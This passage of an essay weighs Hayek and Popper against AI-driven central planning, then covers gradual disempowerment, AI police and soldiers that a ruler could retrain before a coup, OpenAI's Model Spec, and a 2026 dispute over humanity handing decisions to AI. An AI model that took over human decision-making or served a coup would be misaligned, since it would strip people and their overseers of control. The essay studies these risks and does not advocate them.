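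The scoring also favoured the planner. One of the eleven failures was unmet demand for essential goods, and the planner had a rule that pushed the supply of those goods towards at least 94 per cent of demand. The markets had no such rule, though a real government can keep emergency stocks of fuel without planning the whole economy. Another failure was the violation of people's rights, which the program fixed at zero for the planner, so jailing every critic would not have changed its score.

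The benchmark also had an accounting mistake. In the coal-and-steel economy of the previous section, the planner orders 20 units of coal, and industry uses 10 and households get 10. The benchmark would compare all 20 with what households want, so the planner could fall well short before the results showed any shortage. Running more simulations does not fix these faults, because every simulation has them.

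A fairer test would give planners and firms the same production network and give each simulated person only the facts that such a person could know. It would also let firms enter new industries and let both sides invent things. In the present version, innovation is just a penalty that grows when conditions are unstable. Nobody can invent anything, so the benchmark can't test whether competition discovers things that a planner would miss.

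### Computing the plan and getting honest reports

Cottrell and Cockshott had largely answered the computing problem by the 1990s, and Fernández Salguero's program solved a network of 2,600 sectors in under a hundredth of a second. Real plans are harder to solve, but the size of the equations is no longer a good reason to reject planning.

AI also reduces the reporting problem, but less evenly. It helps most with facts that nobody has a reason to hide, such as how much stock is on a shelf or how full a lorry is. Cameras and sensors can record these without anybody filling in a form. AI can also learn some skills that people can't describe, if it can observe enough people using them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that people may keep an advantage in rare situations with few examples to learn from, but they expect this advantage to shrink as AI improves.

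People who gain by lying are a harder problem. Fernández Salguero ran an experiment in which 1,500 simulated people could exaggerate their needs by 15 to 140 per cent to get a larger allocation. An audit caught 91 per cent of the lies, and the penalties left liars worse off on average. But nobody could bribe or deceive the auditor, who also had a fairly accurate independent estimate of each person's needs. A planner with that estimate would hardly need the reports. Real factory managers can also learn what the sensors measure and improve that number at the expense of everything else, which Zou calls metric gaming.

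AI can copy what the café's manager knows today, but the neighbourhood will change, and somebody has to keep learning about it. In the model, a manager who no longer owns her café loses the $30 that came from being able to work alone. If the coordination gain is too small to make up for this loss, she will learn less, and headquarters' copy of her knowledge will gradually go out of date. An AI that tracks the sales figures could do some of the learning instead, but only about things the café already sells.

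### When everyone else has AI

The discovery problem may get harder for planners as AI improves, because the people and companies they plan for will have AI too. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that machines can multiply the contingencies that other machines have to account for. They call this a "red queen" scenario, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in place.

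In their own formula, raising headquarters' capacity from 20 cafés to 80 lowered the threshold for λ from 5.5 to 1.4, but only because the number of cafés stayed at 100. If the same technology helps people open 300 more, headquarters can handle 80 out of 400, and the threshold returns to 5.5. With 1,000 cafés it would be almost 14. AI increases both the planner's capacity and the number of separate things that need attention, so the threshold falls only if capacity grows faster.

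Brynjolfsson and Hitzig still think the overall trend could favour centralization. They cite studies in which a single strong AI agent matched or outperformed several agents working together. Those studies measured how accurately the agents completed assigned tasks, so they are little help in judging whether one agent or a thousand rivals would be more likely to invent a new product like the Walkman.

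AI agents that trade also avoid part of Davidson's criticism. He describes AI as something that tries to work out the right answer before anybody goes to market, and so misses what people learn only by buying and selling. This is a reasonable description of a planner's AI, but an agent that runs a shop buys stock, sets prices and finds out what sells, as a human shopkeeper does. The agent in Project Vend ran its shop badly, but it learned from customers who could refuse to buy. If later versions succeed, they will make the market better at discovery, which will give the planner more to keep up with.

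A difficulty for planners is that there is "no fixed economy waiting to be measured", as Cosmos Institute puts it. A planner who announces next year's target for steel changes what every steel user's AI will do this year, and the planner's forecast has to allow for those responses. The planner and the AIs cannot all work out in advance what they will do, as Popper argued about predictors that influence one another. Approximate forecasts may still be good enough for electricity or bread, where people's wants change slowly, but they are likely to be much worse for industries that AI agents are reinventing.

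A planner could respond by owning all the AI agents, so that no outsiders remained to surprise it. It would then have to do all the inventing itself and still test its inventions on real people. AI can speed this up by proposing a thousand drinks overnight and discarding the obviously bad ones, but finding out how people live with a new product over five years still takes five years. Simulated customers are a poor substitute, at least judging by the digital twins that barely resembled their originals. So the planner would have to run many trials at once and let different agents back different ideas. It would also have to close down its own failures, which it would have less reason to do than a rival would. Such a planner would be imitating a competitive market, much like the socialist state with twenty innovation agencies.

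Markets will not necessarily stay decentralized either. In a 2023 column for Project Syndicate, the economist Daron Acemoglu pointed out that a few large companies were leading AI development and that much of humanity might end up getting its information from the same model. If a million shops used one model to decide what to stock, their decisions would be closer to a single guess than to a million independent ones. If that model underrated portable music players, hardly any shops would sell them, even though no planner had forbidden it.

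AI makes it much easier for one authority to compute a plan, and considerably easier to find out what people already know. It does not yet let that authority skip the trials by which people discover what nobody knows. Total planning is still too risky, especially since a society that had dismantled its markets might find them hard to rebuild. However, far more central direction than today is quite plausible, because most of what a company or a ministry does each week involves no discovery. AI may help people who want to steer a civilization more than it helps central planners, because it can show them sooner what is going wrong, and they do not have to decide what every café should sell. They will still depend on many independent people and machines to try things they would not have thought of.

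## Hayek on rules that nobody designed, and what AI competition does to them

Hayek thought that laws, morals and customs also contain knowledge that nobody can state, and that people who redesign them from scratch will lose it. In *The Fatal Conceit* (1988), he wrote that he always had to smile when scientists ended books on evolution by calling on human reason to "seize the reins and control future development". He would presumably have objected to the subtitle *On the emergence of history's reins* too. In his view, reason developed within rules that people had learned by imitation, and it still depends on them, so nobody can reason independently of them all and design a better set.

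### Grown order and made order

In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, Hayek borrowed two Greek words for order. A *taxis* is an order that somebody makes, such as a line of battle, and a *kosmos* is one that grows, such as a language or a market. A general arranges an army for a purpose, and the arrangement can't be more complicated than the general can keep track of. English can be far more complicated because nobody has to keep track of all of it. It also has no purpose of its own, although people use it for many purposes.

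Hayek pointed out that a chemist makes a crystal by creating conditions in which the atoms arrange themselves, because nobody can build one by placing each atom. The chemist then knows what kind of crystal will form, but not where any particular atom will end up. Similarly, a legislature that changes the law of contract can affect what kind of economy develops, but cannot decide who will do business with whom. People who rely on grown order can influence something much more complex than they could arrange themselves, but they have to give up control of the details.

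Not all rules produce order. If everybody attacked or ran away from every stranger, their behavior would follow a rule, but they would never cooperate. Hayek therefore had to explain how societies came to have rules that do produce order, without assuming that some early lawgiver had understood them.

### How useful rules spread without anyone understanding them

His explanation has four steps:

1. Different groups follow different rules, often for bad reasons or for none.
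2. Some of these rules help a group to feed more people, keep the peace or trade more widely, whether or not its members realize this.
3. Groups with such rules grow and displace their neighbours, or the neighbours copy them.
4. The rules that survive therefore suit circumstances that no member of the group could list.

Suppose two groups live on the same coast. One never fishes in spring because it believes this would anger a god, and the other fishes all year. After some decades the second group has emptied its waters, and its members starve, move away or join the first. The group that remains follows the rule without knowing anything about when fish breed. A reformer who convinces them that the god does not exist has refuted their reason for the rule without showing that the rule is useless.

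Hayek was mainly interested in rules about private property, contract, honesty and saving. He thought people often dislike these rules because human instincts developed in small bands whose members shared what they had. He also stressed that culture evolves much faster than genes do, because people can pick up habits from anyone they imitate and pass on what they learned during their own lives.

Hayek had little direct evidence for this. He called his method a kind of "conjectural history", which tries to explain why some rules prevailed and others did not. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and two colleagues tested the mechanism in 1995, using records from New Guinea to estimate how often groups there broke up or died out. They concluded that a useful custom would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way. Customs can spread much faster by copying, but only if people notice which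 of their neighbours' customs are worth copying. The mechanism Boyd's team tested may well explain some very old institutions, but it is far too slow to adapt laws to AI.

### What a reformer may change

*Hayek and the Forces of History*, a review of *The Fatal Conceit*, sums up the book's view of inherited norms as "we cannot construct them or substitute for them". Hayek's own position was milder. He thought people could criticize any single rule, as long as they judged it by other rules they accepted for the time being. He called this immanent criticism, and wrote that "we can always only tinker with parts of a given whole".

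His example is a society where landowners are allowed to let water run off their land and damage their neighbours' fields. One owner decides to prevent the damage. The neighbours can now plan their planting more reliably, and others may copy the practice until it becomes the rule. The owner did not need a theory of the whole society, because people already accepted that a farmer should be able to count on a crop.

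Hayek gave two reasons why nobody can redesign all the rules at once: the existing rules draw on experience that people only partly know, and the effects of any rule depend on which other rules people follow. Driving on the left, for example, works in London but not in Paris, where everyone else drives on the right. A reformer who wants to change every rule can't predict what a new one will do, because the others are changing too. Popper similarly worried about identifying the effects of reforms afterwards.

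Hayek also placed the burden of proof on those who wanted to reform inherited rules, but he thought they could often meet it. Judges cannot easily reverse a line of decisions that has gone wrong, because people have relied on it, and judge-made law may adapt too slowly to "wholly new circumstances". The old rules on masters and servants, or landlords and tenants, favoured the class that supplied the judges. In such cases a legislature may have to revise whole sections of the law. *The Fatal Conceit* cites Popper on piecemeal improvement and gives copyright, patents and property as examples.

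Immanent criticism works best in a society that already has good principles to appeal to. American abolitionists could quote the Declaration of Independence against slavery. Abolitionists in a society whose laws and religion all supported slavery would have had much less to quote, and the rules they opposed might have been consistent with one another. Hayek thought a rule should apply equally to everybody, a standard that condemns slavery, but he acknowledged that this standard belongs to one tradition.

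### Survivors and free riders

A rule can survive without being good, as when a group prospers by enslaving its neighbours. Critics have likened Hayek to Dr Pangloss, the philosopher in Voltaire's *Candide* who believes that everything is for the best. Whitman discusses the comparison in *Hayek contra Pangloss on Evolutionary Systems*. Hayek himself rejected Pangloss's view, writing that the results of group selection need not be good, any more than cockroaches have moral value because they have survived so long. He claimed only that without property and markets a large part of humanity would fall into poverty and die.

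That claim belongs to economics, and it could be true even if his account of evolution were false. The account of evolution adds only a presumption in favour of old rules, which is hard to limit to the rules Hayek liked. *The Evolution of the Market* remarks that anyone who explains the market by evolution has a serious problem arguing that we ought not to interfere with it. Public pensions and factory inspection have survived for over a century in many of the richest countries, so perhaps the presumption should cover them too.

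Vanberg, in *Spontaneous Market Order and Social Rules* (1986), criticized Hayek's mechanism. If a rule helps the group but disadvantages the people who follow it, those who break it will do better than their neighbours, and selection within the group will work against the rule. Hodgson, in *Hayek's Theory of Cultural Evolution* (1991), called Vanberg's criticisms substantive.

Suppose two villages of 100 people have a rule against overfishing, which 80 people keep in the first village and 20 in the second. Everybody leaves one descendant, plus a bonus equal to the share of the village that keeps the rule. Those who keep it leave 0.1 fewer, because they catch less. In the first village, a rule-breaker leaves 1.8 descendants on average and a rule-keeper 1.7. If children behave like their parents, one generation changes the numbers as follows:

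| | Keepers before | Breakers before | Keepers after | Breakers after | Share of keepers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First village | 80 | 20 | 136 | 36 | 80% → 79% |
| Second village | 20 | 80 | 22 | 96 | 20% → 19% |
| Both together | 100 | 100 | 158 | 132 | 50% → 54% |

The share of rule-keepers falls in each village but rises in the two combined, because the first village grows much faster. Hayek relied on this effect, but it does not last. If the villages stay separate, the overall share of rule-keepers climbs to about 69 per cent after seven or eight generations, then falls towards zero as rule-breakers take over the first village.

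Hayek's defenders have two good replies. One is that villagers can punish people who break the rule, and any penalty that reduces a rule-breaker's number of descendants by more than 0.1 removes the advantage. Hayek said that people may have to be made to obey some rules because each person would gain by ignoring them. Everyone would prefer to leave the effort of punishing to somebody else, but it takes little effort while offenders are rare. The other reply is that rules can spread without groups dying out. *The Evolution of the Market* suggests that a theory like Hayek's should account for how rules survive and get copied, whatever happens to the people who follow them. Including copying makes the mechanism more plausible but weakens the presumption in favour of the rules that survive, since people also copy rules that are merely fashionable or suit the powerful.

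### A constitution by Friedrich Hayek

In the third volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, Hayek designed a constitution unlike anything a country had ever tried, with one assembly to run the government and another to make general laws. People would vote for the lawmaking assembly once in their lives, at 45, choosing members of their own age to serve for fifteen years.

Critics found this hard to reconcile with his warnings about design. The economist James Buchanan, who admired much of Hayek's work, argued that evolved institutions are not guaranteed to be efficient, and that people can and should choose their constitutional rules deliberately. Barry (1982) asked whether the general rules behind a market arise spontaneously or require some design. He noted that Hayek at first thought a market could develop within general codes of law, but later focused almost exclusively on law that judges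 develop case by case.

Defenders can answer that a constitution of general rules resembles the chemist's solution, since it leaves the details to grow. Hayek also said that countries with a firmly established constitutional tradition should not replace their constitutions with his. These are reasonable answers, but they concede that somebody may reason out new rules for a whole society. According to *The Current Evidence for Hayek's Cultural Group Selection Theory* (2010), one critic complained that on Hayek's theory "the best advice we can give is to wait and see", but Hayek evidently did not take that advice. In practice he allowed people to design frameworks, and objected to their using a framework to produce particular results.

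### Fish farms and falling birth rates

Undirected processes can be dangerous even if there is good reason to distrust designers. The blogger Scott Alexander's 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch" names this problem after a god to whom people sacrificed their children. It describes a lake with a thousand fish farms, each earning $1,000 a month before pollution. Each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so no farm earns anything. A filter that stops one farm's waste costs $300 a month. If every farm uses one, each earns $700.

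Any farmer who switches off the filter saves $300 and loses only $1 from the extra pollution. The others see this and do the same, so they all end up back at zero, which nobody wanted. Scott Alexander found the same pattern in arms races and many other competitions. When people compete for one thing, those who sacrifice everything else for it tend to win, and the rest have to copy them or drop out.

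He thought that people escape this fate partly because they have resources to spare and partly because companies have to please customers. Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D similarly note that a company today can succeed while still furthering the values of its owners and employees, because its competitors are also far from maximally efficient. AI-run competitors could come much closer to maximal efficiency. Scott Alexander's solution was a superintelligent AI with human values, powerful enough to stop such competitions everywhere. Hayek would probably have objected strongly to this proposal.

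A Hayekian can cite the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who found many communities that had worked out rules for sharing a fishery or a water supply. At Alanya in Turkey, about a hundred fishermen drew lots for fishing spots and moved along by one spot each day, so that everybody got a turn at the best ones. Cheating was easy to detect, because whoever had that day's good spot would be there to defend it. So what happens at the lake in the essay, where there are no rules, is possible but not inevitable. But the communities that succeeded tended to be small and stable, and the Alanya fishermen needed about ten years of trial and error. Companies that deploy AI compete with strangers around the world and may not have that much time to work out rules.

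The economist Robin Hanson has almost the opposite worry, which he calls cultural drift. He accepts that selection once kept cultures adapted to their circumstances, but thinks it has largely stopped working for norms that whole societies share. Companies still fail every week, so bad business practices tend to disappear. But whole cultures now rarely collapse from famine or conquest, and they have become more alike. Their circumstances also change quickly, and activists change their norms on purpose. He argues that norms that change quickly under weak selection will tend to become less adaptive.

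Hanson's main evidence is that birth rates have fallen below replacement in most rich countries. Women in South Korea now average fewer than one child each. This is especially awkward for Hayek, who said that groups with market morals prevailed through the "comparative increase of population and wealth", because wealth is still growing but population soon may not be. *Is market liberalism adaptive?* argues more generally against Hayek that market-liberal morality is too weak to create groups that last. But falling birth rates do not show that a culture has become worse for the people in it, many of whom are glad to have a choice, or that selection has stopped. The Amish population in the United States doubles about every twenty years, and Hanson expects groups like the Amish to become dominant if nothing else intervenes.

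The two worries are compatible. Competition may force companies to sacrifice things people value, while hardly anything corrects a whole civilization's norms. In both cases, an advocate of steering can reasonably reply to Hayek that leaving things alone is also risky.

### What happens when institutions stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could make this much worse without any AI system rebelling or any dictator seizing control. Their argument runs as follows:

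1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way partly by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If AI does the work and the thinking, people lose much of this influence.
4. Where institutions already reward harmful behaviour, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
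5. Losing influence in one area makes it harder to keep it in another.
6. People could therefore end up unable to affect what happens to them, and perhaps unable to secure what they need to live.

In an invented economy, annual income is 100, of which workers get 60 and owners get 40. AI triples total income to 300, but wages fall to 30 because machines are cheaper. The workers' share drops from 60 per cent to 10, and companies have much less reason to make what workers want. If a family can pay 20 cents for a unit of electricity and a data centre can pay 50, the data centre gets it and the family goes without. The price system is working as Hayek described, as in his example of the electronics company that got the tin.

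States have also needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies. A government that taxes AI companies and uses machines as police does not have to fear a strike or a mutiny. In culture, ideas have so far spread only through human minds. An idea that ruined everyone who held it would tend to run out of followers, but AI systems could keep producing and spreading it. People normally use one of these institutions to correct another, for example by voting for a government that regulates companies. That gets harder if the companies pay for the campaigns and AI writes most of what voters read.

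All this undermines Hayek's premise that a group's population and wealth go together. He measured a group's success by both, and he had little reason to question the premise because, for most of history, it took people to produce wealth and win wars. Rules that made a group stronger usually had to keep many of its members alive and working. If a country can become rich and powerful with few workers and no soldiers, competition could favour rules that strengthen the country but do nothing for most of its people.

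Hayek's theory also gives existing rules less support in the case of AI than he might have wished. He conceded that evolved rules may protect a society from frequent minor disturbances but not from "rare causes of its total disruption". No group has ever survived or failed because of how it handled machines that could replace its members, so inherited rules cannot reflect any experience with such machines.

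### How strong the case is

Most of the evidence for this argument is still indirect. Political scientists have long suspected that governments living on oil money can ignore their citizens because they hardly need to tax them. In 2001 Michael Ross found that oil exporters tend to be less democratic. Ten years later Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over time and found no sign that oil had made them less democratic. Norway was a well-established democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it stayed one, so good institutions may be able to survive such a change if they are already in place.

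Being needed by rulers gives people influence only if they can also withhold their work. After the fourteenth-century plague, landowners all over Europe were short of workers. English labourers gradually gained higher wages and their freedom, but in much of eastern Europe lords eventually tied peasants to the land. AI would threaten the need for people's work even in countries where their ability to withhold it is secure.

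Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, and depict a society heading for catastrophe without serious opposition. But people interpret what is happening to them and organize against it. A forecast can also change what people do, as when customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and bring it down. Jedlička therefore expects conflict well before AI could replace everybody, and thinks the conflict itself might cause the greatest disruption.

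This is a good objection to any claim that disempowerment is inevitable. But resistance would be most effective early, when the harm is still small and easy to dismiss, because a strike by people whose work nobody needs is not much of a threat. People might also ask AI systems what to think about disempowerment. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, warns that AI that steers people's choices on a large scale could inhibit the decentralized learning by which they find things out for themselves. It is unclear how powerful such steering would be. Koralus cites a reanalysis of research on nudges, which are small changes in how choices are presented, that found no evidence of an effect after allowing for unpublished failures. But an AI that talks to someone every day may be much more persuasive than a redesigned form.

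### Adapting property and liability

The best Hayekian answer is to change the general rules without deciding what the economy should produce. Vanberg pointed out that there is "no such thing as a “market as such.”" Every market depends on particular rules about what people may own and do, so legislators who leave today's rules in place for AI are also making a choice. Legislators have made large changes to such rules before, as in 1855, when the British Parliament let investors in companies limit their liability for the companies' debts.

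Liability could prevent some of the harm AI does. Suppose an AI agent saves a company $1 million a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $500 million in damage. The expected damage is $5 million a year, so a company that had to pay for all of it would not use the agent. But a company with only $20 million can pay no more than that, so its expected bill is $200,000 a year and using the agent looks profitable. If the law required insurance for the full amount, the premium would be at least about $5 million, and the company would have to find a safer agent or do without. Legislators would not need to know which agents are dangerous, but insurers would need some way to estimate the risk, which is hard for a technology without a track record.

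Liability law does little about disempowerment, because usually nobody has committed a legal wrong. A translator who loses her customers to a cheaper machine cannot sue its owner, and Hayek would not have wanted her to. Changes to property law could help more. The law could require that everything an AI earns belong to some human being, and could give everybody a share. In the invented economy, a worker whose wages had halved would still be better off with a modest part of the 270 that now goes to owners. Such a law would not control prices or what people buy.

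Alaska has tried something similar with oil. Since 1982 its Permanent Fund has paid nearly every resident the same annual dividend, which people can spend as they like. For decades the state calculated the amount by a formula, but in 2016, when oil revenue had collapsed, the governor vetoed about half of it. The state has often paid less than the formula amount since then. Residents can at least vote against politicians who cut the dividend, but a share in AI earnings would last only as long as people could still make a government honour it.

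## Who chooses the goal, and who holds the power

Even if AI supplied all the knowledge planners lacked, somebody would still have to decide what to use it for. Popper and Hayek both thought choosing a single goal for a whole society leads to coercion, though for different reasons.

### Rival blueprints

In *Utopia and Violence*, an address given in Brussels in June 1947, Popper argued that nobody can prove scientifically that one ideal society is better than another. People can learn from physics how to build a plough or an atomic bomb, but not whether they should. Social science has the same limit, so supporters of two ideals may run out of arguments and still disagree. Popper compared such disagreements to religious ones. Two religions can share a city, but a blueprint for all of society works only if everybody builds the same thing, so the supporters of one ideal must "win over, or else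 crush" the supporters of the others. Because people's aims might change over the long time needed to build such a society, Popper thought the rulers would use propaganda and stamp out even the memory of competing ideals.

Popper's alternative was piecemeal reform, in which governments remove particular evils, for example by building hospitals, and leave happiness to people's private efforts. He thought people agree fairly easily about which evils are worst, because those who suffer from them can describe them, whereas ideals come only from "the dreams of our poets and prophets".

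Disagreement about ideals does not always lead to violence. The Shakers, a religious sect in the United States, lived by a complete blueprint that included celibacy, but they did not use force against anyone. Members could leave, and neighbours could ignore them. Force becomes much more likely when one ideal has to apply to everyone, as it would if somebody chose a goal for a whole civilization.

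Agreement about evils is also harder to reach than Popper suggested. Most people want less poverty but disagree about who should pay for it, and some people regard eating meat as a great evil while others eat it every day. Popper's advice seems to leave little room for the distant future, since he said that "our immediate duties are undoubtedly to the present generation and to the next". But in the same address he feared that nuclear weapons might destroy civilization, and he saw no reason why an international police force should fail to suppress aggression. His advice therefore allows at least the long-run steering needed to prevent a nuclear war, since that protects people alive now as well as their descendants.

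### Three people and three futures

Hayek made a similar argument about economic planning in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944). A planner who decides how many pigs farmers should raise and how many buses should run always takes resources from one aim to serve another. To do this consistently, the planner needs to know the relative importance of every aim. Hayek called such a ranking a "complete ethical code" and thought no society shares one. Voters might agree on having a plan and still reject each particular plan, like a group that agrees to travel together before discussing where to go.

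Suppose Ana, Ben and Chen have to choose one future for everybody. People could stay on Earth and restore its wild places, settle other planets, or use technology to change their own minds and bodies. The three score each future out of ten:

| | Restore Earth | Settle space | Change ourselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Ben | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Chen | 7 | 2 | 8 |

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chen are choosing between three futures. Ana and Chen prefer restoring Earth to settling space. Ana and Ben prefer settling space to changing ourselves. Ben and Chen prefer changing ourselves to restoring Earth. Each future therefore loses to another by two votes to one. If they vote on two futures first and then compare the winner with the third, the third will win, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the outcome.

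The Marquis de Condorcet described such circles in 1785. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a more general result about rules that turn any set of individual rankings into a ranking for the group. With three or more options, no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- If everybody prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
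- No single person's preferences always prevail.

Voting cycles are not necessarily common. If a large number of people ranked three options at random, then about 9 per cent of the time no option would beat both of the others. With ten options, the figure for no option beating all the rest rises to about 49 per cent. Real preferences are not random, and cycles disappear when people's views fall along a single scale, such as how high a tax should be. Views about the long-run future differ in many ways at once, so cycles seem more likely there, but that is a guess.

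The example does show that "what humanity wants" may have no answer even when every person knows exactly what they want. *On Technological Destiny*, an essay by the AI policy writer Dean Ball, goes further and argues that there is no "we" who decides where technology is heading. That is too strong, because in 1987 governments agreed to phase out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer, and eventually every member of the United Nations joined them. But they were removing an evil and did not need to agree on what the world should look like afterwards. If Ana, Ben and Chen add a fourth future, in which a war kills everybody, all three will score it zero and it will lose every vote. They can work together to prevent the war without choosing among the other three futures.

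### Who gets the job

Hayek thought that an assembly could not write a plan by amending one clause at a time, just as it could not run a military campaign that way, because the parts have to fit together. An assembly that could not agree on a plan would eventually delegate the job to experts, who would have to choose between aims that the voters had never ranked. When the results disappointed people, they would demand a leader with the power to get things done.

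He also expected such power to attract the wrong people. A leader imposing one set of aims needs deputies who will carry out cruel orders without objecting, so "the readiness to do bad things becomes a path to promotion and power". Hayek quoted the economist Frank Knight, who thought that people who disliked power were about as likely to run such a state as a tender-hearted person was to become whipping-master on a slave plantation. Hayek added that a would-be dictator can unite a large following most easily around a negative programme, such as hatred of an enemy. Popper had recommended campaigns against evils because people can agree on them, but a demagogue can exploit the same agreement by persuading the public that the evil is a group of people.

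Whether history supports Hayek depends on how much planning he was warning about. Every country that has centrally planned its whole economy in peacetime has been a dictatorship, but the dictatorship usually came first. The Bolsheviks, for example, dispersed Russia's elected assembly in January 1918, ten years before the first five-year plan. The pattern fits Hayek's claim that full planning and democracy are incompatible, but it doesn't show that planning destroyed democracy.

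Moderate planning has mostly not led to serfdom. Britain's Labour government nationalized roughly a fifth of the economy after 1945. In 1947 it gave officials the power to direct people to jobs, which Hayek had said planners would need. But officials seldom used that power, the government dropped it in 1950, and voters removed Labour in 1951. France has had national plans since 1946 and remained a democracy. India had five-year plans and strict industrial licensing when Indira Gandhi suspended civil liberties in 1975, but the crisis began with a court ruling against her election, and Indians voted her out in 1977. Venezuela is a better example for Hayek, since an elected government took over much of the economy and free elections did not survive. Even there, Hugo Chávez had packed the Supreme Court before most of the nationalizations.

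Hayek replied to the British example in a 1956 preface, saying that he had never expected totalitarianism within six years. He said the most important effect of extensive government control was a slow "alteration in the character of the people", perhaps over one or two generations. Seventy years later, it is hard to find much sign of this in Britain. Defenders can say that Hayek warned of a tendency and that Britain turned back in time. But if countries can turn back so often, moderate planning is much less dangerous than his title suggested. The Swedish welfare state, often cited against him, is a weaker counterexample, because Hayek accepted that a rich society could guarantee everyone a minimum income.

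### What AI changes

AI could find out far more about what people want than any election does. It could interview Ana, Ben and Chen for hours and establish that the scores in the table are exactly right. Adding them up gives 18 for restoring Earth, 15 for changing ourselves and 11 for settling space, so restoring Earth wins. But a planner who cares most about whoever does worst would prefer changing ourselves to restoring Earth, because restoring Earth leaves Ben with 1, while changing ourselves leaves nobody with less than 3. The scores don't determine which rule to use. Somebody has to choose one, and also decide whether a 10 from Ana means the same as an 8 from Chen and how to count people who are not yet born.

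AI may still make agreement easier. In 2024 Michael Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a language model write statements intended to express the common ground in small British groups that disagreed about political questions. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. This is closer to what Popper meant by reasonableness, since people changed their own minds. But the questions concerned ordinary public policy rather than decisions that people would have to live with for centuries.

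The effect on power is more worrying. Hayek's argument about cruel deputies depends on the ruler needing deputies. A government that taxes AI companies and uses machines as police may not need them. Ball (2026) warns in *Introducing Intelligence Age* that people could then keep the vote but lose their influence. He now heads an OpenAI team that studies how to preserve a free society, though he was giving his own views.

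Replacing human officials with AI would remove some of the people Hayek feared, because an AI tax inspector would have no reason to take bribes, but it would also remove people who refuse orders. In August 1991, a coup by Soviet hardliners in Moscow collapsed within three days, partly because officers of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. Robot soldiers would refuse only if someone had trained them to, and a ruler who controlled their training could change that training before attempting a coup.

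### One rulebook or many AIs

The most direct way to stop anyone from having that much control is to let many people train AI for themselves. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, argued for this in *The Future Worth Building Is Human* (July 2026). The company takes from Hayek the idea that useful knowledge is scattered among the people who do the work, and adds that values are scattered in the same way. A few companies currently decide the values of nearly all the AI in use. Thinking Machines warns that a single place where this happens, however well run, "becomes a locus of power to be captured".

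It also describes how uniformity could get worse. Each laboratory uses its last big model to help train and grade the next, so each generation inherits its predecessor's tendencies, and everyone gets the same result. Giving such a model written instructions changes only its surface habits. Thinking Machines therefore wants organizations and individuals to be able to adjust the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. It hopes that people in different places will train different AIs, which will disagree, compete and learn from one another.

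Thinking Machines sells tools for customizing models, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the point about capture is good. A shopkeeper and a chef don't need to agree on what their AIs should value. However, Ana, Ben and Chen would still have to share one planet. Three loyal AIs might negotiate better than their owners, but they would start from the same three rankings. Customization also helps people who want to do harm, as Thinking Machines admits. If a million organizations can retrain powerful models and one in 100,000 wants help with a biological weapon, ten organizations will be trying to get that help.

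OpenAI relies more on common rules. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of these rules in October 2026, based on five values that include minimizing harm and being faithful to human intent. OpenAI sets limits that nobody else can override, and developers and users direct the model within them. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage warning that a model which privately decides "what future society should choose" would undermine human agency. In March, OpenAI had said it does not want its models to pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative. It explained that if it trained them to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

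Popper and Hayek could have agreed with much of that. In *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek distinguished a highway code, which everybody has to follow, from an order telling people where to drive. A rule that no AI may help anyone make a biological weapon is like the highway code, and it works only if it covers every powerful model. The public can also read and criticize one published rulebook more easily than a million private ones.

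But OpenAI, a private company, writes this highway code. Mowshowitz found that the October version made a rule about controlling the side effects of a model's actions one that users can override, and dropped sections telling the model to love humanity and to be curious. OpenAI made these changes for everyone who uses its models without giving them a vote, though the changes may be sensible and Mowshowitz thought most of the edits were improvements. Common rules are most defensible for the few dangers that a single exception could let through, and Thinking Machines has the better argument about everything else.

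### The dispute over handing over decisions

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both assume that people should choose the goals. In November 2026, AI companies argued in public about whether people still should once AI is far more capable than any person. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that many at Anthropic thought humanity should give some decision-making power to such systems. According to people familiar with the internal discussions, some employees believed that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand over authority instead of fighting to keep it. Proponents argue that once AI can prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it do so becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare handing over authority to letting cars drive themselves once statistics show that they crash less.

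Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day. In a post quoted in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He distinguished an AI that governs from one that completes a task, such as designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. Mills had noted that in February Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over", but also that he had spoken of "many cases where we do want to stay in charge".

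Observers disagreed about the denial. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thought it was reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from what other Anthropic leaders had said. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thought the denial matched Amodei's other public statements.

Among rival executives, Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," and Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they talked about human control but changed little about what they built.

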